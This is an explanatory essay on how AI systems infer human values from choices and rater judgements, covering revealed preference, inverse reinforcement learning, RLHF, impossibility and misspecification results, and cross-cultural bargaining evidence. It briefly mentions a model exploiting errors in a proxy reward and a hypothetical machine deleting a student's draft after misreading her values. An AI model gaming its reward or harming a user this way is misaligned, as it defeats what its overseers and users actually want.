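# Bias in inferring human values from choices and rater judgements

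## How AI systems infer values from choices and ratings

Value learning is the practice of inferring what people value from data about them, so that an AI system can act on it. Some of the data record behaviour, such as what people buy, which route they drive and which film they watch to the end. The rest are mostly ratings, in which a person (a rater, usually paid) compares or scores a system's answers. Builders of AI systems turned to such data because nobody knows how to write down, in a form a machine could optimise, everything that makes an answer helpful or an outcome good. Inference avoids this problem, but it requires an assumption about how what people do relates to what they care about. Critics say this assumption fails because the inference picks up how people behave at one time, in one kind of economy and at one level of income, and engineers then take the result for human values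 in general.

People in this dispute use its key terms inconsistently. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that definitions of the task were diverse, often shallow and in some papers absent. It therefore helps to define "choice", "preference" and "value" with a small example first.

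### Choice, preference and value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a dinner guest, Erna, who can take the last apple in the fruit basket for dessert or go without. Because she is polite, she goes without, but she would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange.

Erna's choice is what she did, which was to go without dessert. A preference is a ranking of options, and an observer who saw only that evening would conclude that she ranks no dessert above an apple. The case with the orange shows that this is wrong, or at least badly incomplete. Her value is what she cares about and would give as her reason, here something like not taking the last piece from the others. Asking her might not settle the matter either, since a guest who left the apple out of politeness may also say she is full to be polite.

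A standard repair is to redescribe the options, so that "the last apple" and "an apple with an orange beside it" count as different things. Erna's choices are then perfectly consistent. But the observer has to know about table manners to describe the options properly, and the record of choices doesn't contain that knowledge. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a ranking is a product of what they care about and a poor substitute for it. Gabriel (2020) adds in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that many things people value, such as friendship and justice, have no market price or a badly distorted one.

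### Revealed preference

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, partly because they can observe choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she chose X from a set of options that also contained Y. A ranking inferred from behaviour is called a revealed preference, and one based on what people say is called a stated preference. Economists also use a consistency check called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, someone who chooses X when Y is available should not choose Y and reject X on another occasion when both are available.

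*Revelation of Preferences* (Laffont, 2018) states that a rational consumer must prefer the bundle of goods she bought to any bundle that costs less. On this rule, a shopper who spends £40 has ranked her basket above every cheaper one. Her purchase gives no evidence about how she ranks a £90 basket, and if £40 was all she had, no purchase she could make would provide any. At the same prices, a rich household's purchases therefore reveal preferences over far more of the available goods than a poor household's do. A person's choice set consists of the options she could in fact have taken, given money, time, law and knowledge, and a revealed preference covers only that set.

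Economists disagree over how literally to take the idea that preferences are the ranking implicit in people's choices. Hausman (2012) criticises this view, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists never followed Samuelson in discarding mental states. One reason is that choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. A student chooses a degree course based on what she thinks it will lead to, and if she is wrong, her choice is a poor guide to what she wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the dominant practice in AI alignment does not yet account for these arguments.

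### From behaviour to a reward function

AI researchers represent a machine's goal as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine receives those numbers as it acts and learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest total. In inverse reinforcement learning, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the learner receives a record of the situations an expert was in and the actions she took, and infers the reward function that best explains those actions. The survey notes that this function may not match the true one.

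Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from the convenient case in which the observed behaviour is optimal. They characterised every reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal and found a large set. The set always includes the function that gives every outcome zero, since all behaviour is then equally good. To choose one function, they added a rule of thumb that favours the one separating the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. The final selection therefore came from the researchers' rule and not from the data, and later proofs make this difficulty precise. Economics has closely related methods. O'Briant (2024) connects Ng and Russell's method to a procedure that the econometrician John Rust published in 1987 for estimating how people make sequences of choices.

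People do not behave optimally, of course, and a method that assumed they did would have to explain every slip as a desire. The usual remedy is a model of the chooser, that is, an assumed link between what someone wants and what she chooses, with some room for error. The most common one in AI goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give it, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β, the "rationality parameter", sets how reliably people pick what is best for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1 this becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

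P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options. Economists call this formula the binary logit model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

Inferring rewards from choices means using the formula in reverse. If raters compare answers A and B 100 times and choose A 73 times, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A's reward is about 1 higher than B's. An even split gives a gap of 0, an 88% choice rate a gap of about 2, and a 95% rate a gap of about 3. Only the gaps are meaningful, because adding 10 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged.

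The result depends on the analyst's assumptions. If the analyst had assumed people were half as reliable (β = 0.5), the same 73% would have given a gap of 2. The original calculation also gives a gap of 1 whether the 73% comes from one hesitant rater who leans towards A or from a hundred raters of whom 73 are sure of A and 27 are sure of B, although the first case is a mild preference and the second is a firm disagreement.

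### From ratings to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this formula to ratings. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* where no reward function was available. A person compared pairs of short clips of a machine's behaviour, and the method treated the person's preferences as if a reward function had generated them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step pipeline for language models.

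Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect records that each contain a prompt, the answer a rater preferred and the answer she rejected. They use these records to fit a reward model, which predicts how a person would score an answer, by adjusting it until the Bradley-Terry formula gives the raters' actual choices as high a probability as possible. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.31, and if it scores it 1 point below, the penalty is about 1.31. Reducing the penalty therefore moves the scores towards the raters' choices. If raters split 73–27 on the same pair, the average penalty is lowest when the scores differ by almost exactly 1, because the formula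 converts that gap into a probability of about 73%.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also includes in its summary of the method a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from a reference version of itself. Developers need a limit like this because the reward is, in Lambert's account, at best a proxy for what they want, and a model trained too hard against a proxy ends up exploiting the proxy's errors. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, but keeps the same assumption about raters.

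By 2026, human ratings were only one of several things developers used to train AI assistants. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of the book, calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", the stage in which developers turn a predictor of text into an assistant. Developers also train on example answers and on tasks where a program can check the result. Much of the feedback now comes from AI judges, which are language models that compare or score answers in place of human raters. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who switch to AI judges complain that human raters are expensive, slow and unreliable. Human ratings can still influence the feedback after the switch, because a judge gets its standard of a good answer from written instructions or from its own training, which may include earlier human ratings.

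### Two charges against the inference

One criticism is that the values inferred from choices and ratings are those of people in a particular period and kind of society, not of people in general. Smart and colleagues, who make the recent version of this criticism in a review of alignment papers, trace the field's methods to an economic theory in which preferences hardly change over time and hardly differ between classes, societies and cultures. They contrast this theory with a point from anthropology, that humans did not live in market economies for 99% of their history.

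That figure is about institutions, and more evidence would be needed to show that people outside markets want different things. The criticism also has a weaker and a stronger version, which are easily confused. The weaker version is that particular rankings vary, so a ranking learned from today's shoppers would be wrong about a foraging band or a medieval village. The stronger version is that describing a person as ranking everything on one scale and picking the top option fits market life and little else. A defender of reward functions can accept the weaker version and collect more data. She can answer the stronger one by saying that a reward function can include a taste for sharing or gift-giving as well as a taste for money. This answer is somewhat unsatisfying, because a function flexible enough to fit any conduct explains little, but it does mean that examples of generous societies will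 not refute her.

The other charge is that the picture is income-dependent, meaning that it changes with a person's means even when her values stay the same. The simplest cause is a limited choice set, as with the £40 shopper. Gabriel discusses another cause, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to going without. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what a person's circumstances allow. An analyst who knows a person's budget can allow for a narrow choice set, but adaptive preferences are harder to correct for, because someone who has stopped wanting more may keep choosing little for some time after the budget has grown.

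Economists can partly answer the objection about income. Their theory separates preferences from budgets, so when a household buys better food after a pay rise, they attribute the change to a larger budget rather than new preferences. This requires data on the budget, and a rating record contains a prompt and two answers but nothing about the rater's means. However, neither answer costs the rater anything, so income does not directly affect the comparison as it does a purchase. If income matters for ratings, it must do so through who does the rating, or through what raters' circumstances have taught them to find useful. There is therefore less reason to presume that income affects ratings than that it affects shopping data.

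### Where the distortion can enter

History and income can affect the inference through the people observed, the situation in which they choose, and the model that links their choices to their values.

The values a system infers depend first on whom its developers watch or hire. When OpenAI's researchers tuned the language model GPT-3 on ratings, they wrote that they had aligned it to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". Smart and colleagues quote this passage as a rare acknowledgement of the difficulty.

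The slides for Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give an example in which a large conference trains an AI assistant on past peer reviews. One reviewer, a senior professor with a light teaching load, writes 800 words per paper. Another, a junior researcher who works 60 hours a week and writes reviews at midnight, writes 400. The difference may reflect how much time they have rather than how thorough they are. Review length depends on both time and what reviewers care about, so quite different people can write reviews of the same length. The same problem arises with money, because what people spend depends on their income as well as on what they value.

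The model of the chooser can be wrong even when the people and the situation are well chosen. Boltzmann rationality treats departures from the best choice as noise, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many real departures are systematic, such as weighing losses more heavily than gains, sticking too close to the first number heard, and answering differently when the wording changes. The model also implies that adding a third option cannot change the odds between the other two, yet adding the orange changes Erna's choice from a certain no to a certain yes. Using a model that is wrong about how people choose is called misspecification. The fitting procedure will still return a reward function, and nothing in the output will show that it is mistaken.

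People use "bias" for all of these failures, but they are of three different kinds. Statistical bias is an error that stays in the same direction however much data one collects, and the conference would introduce it by using length to measure thoroughness. A cognitive bias is a systematic distortion in a person's judgement, as when a reviewer marks a decent paper down because the previous one was brilliant. Unfair representation occurs when some people's choices count too little. If the organisers draw mainly on the most productive reviewers, they will hear too little from junior staff, carers and people who write slowly in English, and the assistant will serve those people worse.

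The three kinds of bias can occur separately. Drawing equally on every reviewer would correct the unfair representation but not the mistake about length. If an analyst knows about a cognitive bias and includes it in the model of the chooser, it need not distort the estimate. An estimate can also be free of statistical bias and accurately describe what a group of raters prefers, but developers can still be wrong to use it for everyone else.

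## Proofs of what choices alone cannot show

Every method of inferring rewards from choices needs a model of how people choose, and the usual models are inaccurate. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot solve this problem by learning the model from the same choices, because no amount of observation alone is enough to determine both what a person wants and how she tends to go wrong in pursuing it.

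### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into her reward function and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases, including forgetfulness, overconfidence and false beliefs. An observer sees only the policy that the two produce together, which is what she would do in each situation she might face. A planner and a reward function are "compatible" with her policy if together they produce exactly that policy, and the observer's task is to find the right compatible pair.

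The proof assumes the easiest case for the observer, in which he already knows a person's whole policy and how her environment works. He can predict everything she will do, so further observation would teach him nothing. Even so, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because one can always choose a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives.

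Erna, the dinner guest who politely left the last apple, shows how bad a compatible pair can be. On the sensible reading she wanted the apple and cared more about her manners. Three other pairs fit her behaviour just as well, and would fit anyone's:

- A rational planner with a tailored reward. The reward function gives 1 to whatever Erna in fact does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and she takes the action with the highest score. On this account she has never made a mistake.
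- A planner that minimises the negated reward. The reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest score. Everything she has ever done was then the thing she least wanted.
- A planner that ignores reward. She would have acted in the same way whatever she wanted, so her reward function can be zero everywhere.

Each pair implies that Erna leaves the last apple and takes it when there is also an orange. The pairs give the same predictions as the sensible reading for every possible test of her behaviour, so no such test can tell them apart. But they have different implications for how a helper should act. A machine that maximised the first reward function would help Erna to go on exactly as she does now, errors included. One that maximised the second would steer her towards anything she doesn't normally do, and one that maximised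 the third would have no reason to do anything.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the true pair also gives a pair that fits the same behaviour. For example, a father who wants his children to be healthy and mostly succeeds behaves exactly like one who wants them to be ill and is extremely bad at achieving it.

Armstrong and Mindermann quantify the danger using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues. Regret is the difference between the reward a machine achieves and the most it could have achieved, measured by the person's true reward function. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. If every reward function is compatible with what the machine has observed, that one could be the person's true reward function.

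The ambiguity between planner and reward can remain no matter how many environments an observer watches the chooser in. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found is milder, because watching an optimal chooser in enough different environments can remove much of it.

### Why the simplest explanation may be false

None of this would worry most scientists much yet, because unlimited hypotheses fit any data and people normally deal with that by preferring simple ones. Nobody takes seriously the hypothesis that the father is trying to make his children ill, and one might hope that this is because it is needlessly complicated.

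Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity isn't enough to identify the true pair of planner and reward function. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the policy, and no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But each of the three strange pairs can be built from the policy with a few extra lines of code. "Take the action with the highest score" requires only a loop and a comparison. The strange pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Reversing the signs of the true pair also adds almost no complexity, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

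The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single symbol stood for the true pair. The paper excludes such languages by requiring that a few basic operations have short programs, but it acknowledges that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex than the strange ones. Unlike the policy, the true pair has to specify where the person goes wrong and by how much. Their example is an experiment on anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a judgement. The last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A program for the policy only has to reproduce the prices people would pay, while a program for the true pair must also specify what each person would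 have paid for every product without the number, and separate out the effects of every other bias.

Even if this last step is wrong, the rest of the argument largely holds. If the true pair were as simple as the strange ones, simplicity would no longer favour the wrong answer, but it still would not pick out the right one.

### What a normative assumption adds

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes them as assumptions about someone's preferences, beliefs or biases that observation cannot fully establish. One example is the assumption that anchoring is a bias.

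The chocolate data fit two explanations equally well. An irrelevant number may have misled the buyers, or people may enjoy paying amounts that resemble their social security numbers. Everyone rejects the second explanation, but the prices alone give no reason to. Once an analyst labels the effect a mistake, she can estimate its size and subtract it. In one of his scenarios, Armstrong is hopeful that a few labels of this kind would help a lot.

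Some normative assumptions are hard to object to, such as the assumption that people are usually trying to get what they want. It rules out the interpretation that the father is trying to make his children ill and failing. Other assumptions are more contentious, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a study of the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

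On this view, how someone's behaviour is divided into wants and mistakes partly reflects the culture of whoever divides it. This bears on the charge that inferred values are historically specific. Suppose a family spends a year's savings on a funeral. If one analyst calls this poor planning and another calls it fulfilling a duty, they will infer different values from the same records. Collecting records from every society and century would not remove the difference, because it comes from the analysts.

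### How much error the standard models tolerate

In practice, an analyst writes down a model of the chooser and hopes that a nearly correct model will give a nearly correct reward function. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this goes badly. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she has underestimated the work, as people usually do. An analyst who assumes that she overvalues immediate pleasures may conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. A machine designed to please her might then delete the draft so that she could write it again.

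Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in three common models still allow the reward function to be inferred successfully. They assumed unlimited data, so that any remaining error comes from the model, and judged success by two standards. The lower standard requires the inferred reward function to identify the best course of action. The higher standard requires it to rank every course of action correctly, which matters when the best one is unavailable.

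The model that assumes perfect choice fails both standards if it contains any error. Boltzmann rationality meets the lower standard for anyone who takes the best actions more often than any others and takes every action at least occasionally, however odd the pattern of her mistakes. It meets the higher standard of ranking everything correctly only if its sole error is in β, the rationality parameter. The third model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people give up some reward for varied behaviour. It also meets the higher standard only if its sole error is in the weight it gives to variety.

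These results also require the analyst to know the person's discount rate, which is how much less she values a reward next year than the same reward now, and how her environment works, including the chance that each action leads to each result. If the analyst is even slightly wrong about either, none of the three models is guaranteed to identify even the best course of action. But Skalse and Abate counted a reward function as either right or wrong in that paper, and they expected small errors in either to yield roughly similar recommendations.

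Skalse and Abate (2024) tested that expectation a year later in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured error on a scale where two reward functions are 0 apart if they rank all courses of action identically and 1 apart if they are exact opposites. If the assumed discount rate or environment differs at all from the true one, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

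A kind of loan shows how such a small mistake can matter so much. If someone values a reward next year at 0.90 of the same reward now, an option that gives her 900 units of reward today and takes away 1,000 next year is worth nothing to her, so it doesn't affect her choices. An analyst who assumes a rate of 0.91 sees that she is indifferent and also records the option as worth nothing. At his rate, though, her actual rewards come to 900 − 910 = −10. If the amounts were a thousand times larger, she would still be indifferent, and he would be wrong by 10,000. The theorem sets no limit on the size of rewards, so a tiny error in the rate can conceal an error of any size in the reward.

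Few people's wants contain enormous components that cancel out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions under consideration might avoid the result, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward function. The theorem concerns what an analyst can guarantee, and the usual error may be much smaller than the worst case.

They also considered small errors in the record of behaviour. With these, the standard noisy models cannot guarantee any error below 1, so the inferred ranking could be close to the reverse of the true one. In the simplest case, a person barely prefers A to B. If she picks A 51% of the time and the record shows 49%, the inferred preference is reversed. The scale counts this as a total failure because it ignores the strength of preferences, although the mistake would do her very little harm.

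Errors in β are harmless in these theorems, but they can matter in practice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022), which combined simulations with a study of real users, found that overestimating people's rationality can badly damage the inferred reward. This is probably because real data are limited, and overestimating rationality gives each mistake too much weight. The paper also found that estimating β separately for each kind of feedback improved the results, even when people's mistakes were systematic. Giving a demonstration is harder than answering a comparison, so the two may need quite different values of β.

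Systematic mistakes can even help an observer infer what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a small example in which a person must decide whether to go near a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward she prefers, so an observer cannot tell which one that is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better, but the observer can infer her preference from this only if he knows she is over-optimistic.

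### Mistakes about the options

A learner can correctly model how people choose but be wrong about which options they were choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. She misses a cheaper packet nearby with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

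Under Boltzmann rationality, an option's reward matters only relative to those of the other options in the choice set. If the learner includes an option the person never had, it will treat that option as one she turned down.

Low income can distort what any record of spending shows about a person's preferences. Suppose a woman eats noodles at home on 95 nights out of 100 and goes to a restaurant on the other 5. A learner that assumes she chose freely every night applies the Bradley-Terry formula and infers a strong preference for noodles, with a reward gap of ln(95/5) = 2.94. But she could afford the restaurant on only 10 of those nights. Noodles were her only option on the other 90, so those nights carry no information about how she ranks the two. On the 10 nights when she had a choice, she chose noodles 5 times and the restaurant 5 times, which gives a gap of ln(5/5) = 0 and means she was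 indifferent.

The two estimates lead to quite different predictions. If her pay rose so that she could go out every night, and her tastes stayed the same, the first estimate would still have her at the restaurant on 5 nights in 100. The second would have her there on 50. The result is very sensitive to the number of free nights, which a list of her dinners does not include:

| Nights she could afford the restaurant | Noodles on those nights | Restaurant on those nights | Gap in favour of noodles |
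|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 2.94 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | −1.61 |

The same 100 dinners are consistent with either a strong liking for noodles or a fairly strong liking for the restaurant. More dinners would not help, since a record ten times as long with the same proportions gives the same estimate, 2.94. The mistaken estimate even looks more reliable than the correct one, because it appears to rest on 100 choices, while the correct one rests on 10. The ordinary 95% confidence interval is about 2.0 to 3.8 for the mistaken estimate and about −1.2 to 1.2 for the correct one.

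A bank statement would help, but it might not settle the matter. She could perhaps have afforded an eleventh restaurant meal by missing a payment to her mother. Whether that night counts as free depends on how firmly she is committed to the payment, which depends partly on her values.

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from such mistakes in simulations. A simulated person chose the best route across a grid with patches of lava from one set of routes, while the learner assumed she had chosen from another set. They compared how well the learner acted with how well it would have acted had it known the real set. They ran 24 trials for each of five kinds of mistake. The median loss was zero for every kind, so most mistakes did not change what the learner did.

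The average loss was −0.04, a very slight gain, when the learner assumed too many options but the person could still choose the best one. It was 0.23 when the learner assumed too many and the best one was out of her reach. It rose to 2.06, with a loss close to 25 in one trial, when the best option was out of her reach and the real and assumed sets each contained options missing from the other. Her choice could then be the worst in the learner's set, and the learner would conclude that she wanted the opposite of what she did want.

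They suggest that designers should lean towards assuming too many options, since this makes the worst situation less likely. They also prove that mistakes about the options do no harm on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and the learner is equally likely to err in either direction.

Neither condition holds for poor people. Someone who would eat at the restaurant if she could afford it does not make the same choice from both sets. A learner that assumes everyone can afford everything always overestimates people's means. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew their sets of options at random, which they say is unrealistic. A low income rules out options by price, including many of the things people would most like to have, and the people it affects most resemble the simulated walker who cannot take the best route. Applying the advice to assume more options to spending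 data therefore requires checking what people could afford.

### Learning people's biases from behaviour

Shah and colleagues knew about the impossibility proof and wanted to find out how much could be learned despite it. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, taking in a map and a reward function and producing behaviour. They could then search for the reward function that would lead the network to produce the behaviour they had observed.

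Because of this proof, the researchers had to add something to the data. In one version, they told the network what the person wanted in some tasks, so that it could learn her biases there and apply them to other tasks. In the other, they gave it no rewards, but started it as a nearly perfect planner and then let it adjust. Both versions require assuming that a person has the same biases in similar tasks. Each also requires a normative assumption, because someone has to declare either what the person wanted in the first tasks or that she is fairly competent.

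They tested the method on 12 kinds of simulated person moving around a grid. Some were short-sighted, some overconfident, some tempted by nearby rewards, and half of them also acted with random noise. The score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred reward function:

| What the learner assumed or learned | Average share of reward |
|---|---|
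| Assumed that people choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Learning the biases was therefore better than assuming the wrong ones, as long as the learner had one of the two kinds of help. Without either, it recovered almost nothing. Yet the unaided version was the best at predicting behaviour. For simulated people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of their moves on new grids, and no other version predicted more than 63.6%. The experiment illustrates the impossibility proof, because a developer who picked the system that best predicted people would have chosen the one whose reward function was nearly worthless.

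The method also lost accuracy because its network only approximated planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with exact calculation and assumed near-perfect choice, the score for people who did choose perfectly rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. The exact version beat the learned versions for every simulated person who acted without noise, including all the biased ones, but its score fell to 8.7% for people who were unbiased but noisy. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, learners will need to combine data with what psychologists know about human biases. Better networks may have reduced the loss from approximation since 2019, but they would not remove the need for an assumption about how people choose.

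### Inferring values from other values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from a different gap in the data. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never met one there and so has never shown this by his behaviour. He is equally sure that the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, feels the same. He can tell because a scorpion threatens other things that nearly everyone cares about, such as health.

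He argues that values have a rational structure. People value some things for their own sake and others as means to those things, and an observer who knows part of the structure can work out more of it. In his main example, a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine will help. An ordinary learner might wrongly infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding.

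His formula for this sets the value of an outcome equal to its value in itself plus the difference the person believes it makes to other things she cares about. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it 0. She thinks her risk is 20% without the vaccine and 5% with it. If vaccination has no value in itself, it is worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her. If she came to think the vaccine useless, that value would fall to 0, although she would dislike flu as much as ever. A single ranking records that she prefers vaccination to no vaccination but not why, and an observer needs the reason to predict her choices when her circumstances change.

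Recording the reason for a preference would also help when income changes. Suppose the noodle eater likes noodles mainly because they leave money for the rent. After a pay rise, she would value noodles less but care about her home just as much. A learner that had recorded her reason would predict this, while one that had recorded only that she ranked noodles above a restaurant meal would have to treat it as a change of preference.

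The argument only partly answers the impossibility proof. It makes the mild normative assumption that people choose sensible means to their ends. Without it, one could reverse the sign of every value Miriam has, suppose that she reliably picks the worst means to her ends, and predict the same vaccination. De Font-Reaulx also assumes that the observer already knows something about what people believe and want. He reports no experiment of his own, so we don't yet know how much of a real person's values a machine could fill in this way.

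He leaves open what to do about false beliefs. If someone smokes because she thinks it is nearly harmless, a machine could serve the wish she has or the one she would have if she knew the risks. Adaptive preferences raise a similar difficulty. A person who has stopped wanting what she cannot get may have perfectly rational values built around low expectations, and tracing her means back to her ends would not show whether she would have different ends if she had more.

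### From proofs to real data

The impossibility proof also applies to speech, because talking counts as behaviour in the proof. A person who says she would rather eat out might be lying, or might be a planner who always says the reverse of what she thinks. Asking people is still useful because most analysts will grant that people usually mean what they say. Under that assumption, an analyst can learn things from one conversation that they could not learn from watching a thousand dinner choices. However, errors in what people say about themselves then affect the estimate of their values.

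The theorems about small errors matter more for some data than for others. Discount rates strongly affect choices about saving, studying or paying off a debt, because the person is weighing the present against the future. A rater comparing two finished answers does little of this, so a wrong discount rate should matter much less. But someone interpreting the ratings can still confuse planner and reward. If raters choose longer answers, they may value detail, or they may be tired and take length as a sign of quality.

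Experiments are needed to measure how large the errors are with real people, and the little evidence available is moderately encouraging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises work by Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried many models of the chooser taken from psychology. A wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, as the theorems suggest, but the errors shrank as the model improved. This suggests that not every small mistake in the model causes large errors.

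Theorems and simulations of this kind cannot establish whether people in other societies want different things, because researchers start with a reward function and work out whether an observer could recover it. A hunter who shares his kill may care about his neighbours, or he may share because he cannot store the meat and expects them to repay him. To find out which, a researcher has to find people in a similar position who can store meat and see whether they still share it.

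## Evidence across societies and periods on whether preferences are historically specific

Anthropologists have run bargaining games for real money among foragers, herders and small farmers, and economists have compared people who grew up under different economic systems in what had been one country. Both kinds of evidence bear on Smart and colleagues' charge that AI alignment research wrongly treats people in market economies as representative of people in general.

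### What the review of alignment papers found

Smart and colleagues did not study people's values themselves. They read 94 papers on value alignment and scored what each one assumed about values. Two of five readers scored every paper, and the review reports how often their answers matched:

| What the papers did | Share of papers | Readers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
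| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Used utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Did not say which people's values | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Described values without social context | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |
| Treated values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

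The last row bears most directly on history, but its evidence is the weakest. Two readers of the same paper gave the same answer only about half the time. The scoring rule also counted a paper as treating values as static if it didn't explain changes in them, so a paper that never mentioned time would be counted. Smart and colleagues put their average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen figures they report average about 70%.

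The sampling matters more for the rows on preferences and utility. Smart and colleagues began with four highly cited papers on training from preferences, including the 2017 paper on comparing clips of a machine's behaviour and OpenAI's paper on tuning GPT-3. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, and kept the 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Such a search will mostly find work on preference learning, so 82% and 87% are better read as describing that literature than everyone who works on alignment. Smart and colleagues call the 87% unsurprising because RLHF has utility maximisation built in.

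I would put most weight on the finding that few papers say whose values they mean.

 

That finding shows that researchers seldom ask the question, but it doesn't show that their answer is wrong. One 2018 paper in the sample claims that its method is neutral between ethical outlooks and legal systems as long as people supply enough feedback. If that were true, not saying who those people are would do little harm.

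Smart and colleagues take their evidence of actual error from anthropology, mainly from David Graeber. They say economists assume that people are entirely self-interested and calculate how best to get what they want. In their view, these values come from living in market societies. This can be tested, because if markets make people selfish, people who have little to do with markets should be less selfish.

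### Bargaining games in 15 small-scale societies

For decades, nearly all participants in economists' bargaining experiments were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, describe how twelve field researchers ran the same games in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. Three of the societies foraged, six practised slash-and-burn farming, four were nomadic herders and two farmed on a small scale.

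The main experiment was the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with a second, who can accept or reject the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The players didn't know who their partners were, and the sums were substantial by local standards. Students who play the game offer 40% to 45% on average, most often exactly half, and they reject offers of 20% about half the time. If both players cared only about money, the first would offer as little as possible and the second would accept any offer above zero.

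The 15 societies varied much more than student groups do. Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon offered an average of about a quarter of the money, and whale hunters in Lamalera, Indonesia, offered a little under 60%. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half. But people did not behave as purely selfish players would in any of the societies.

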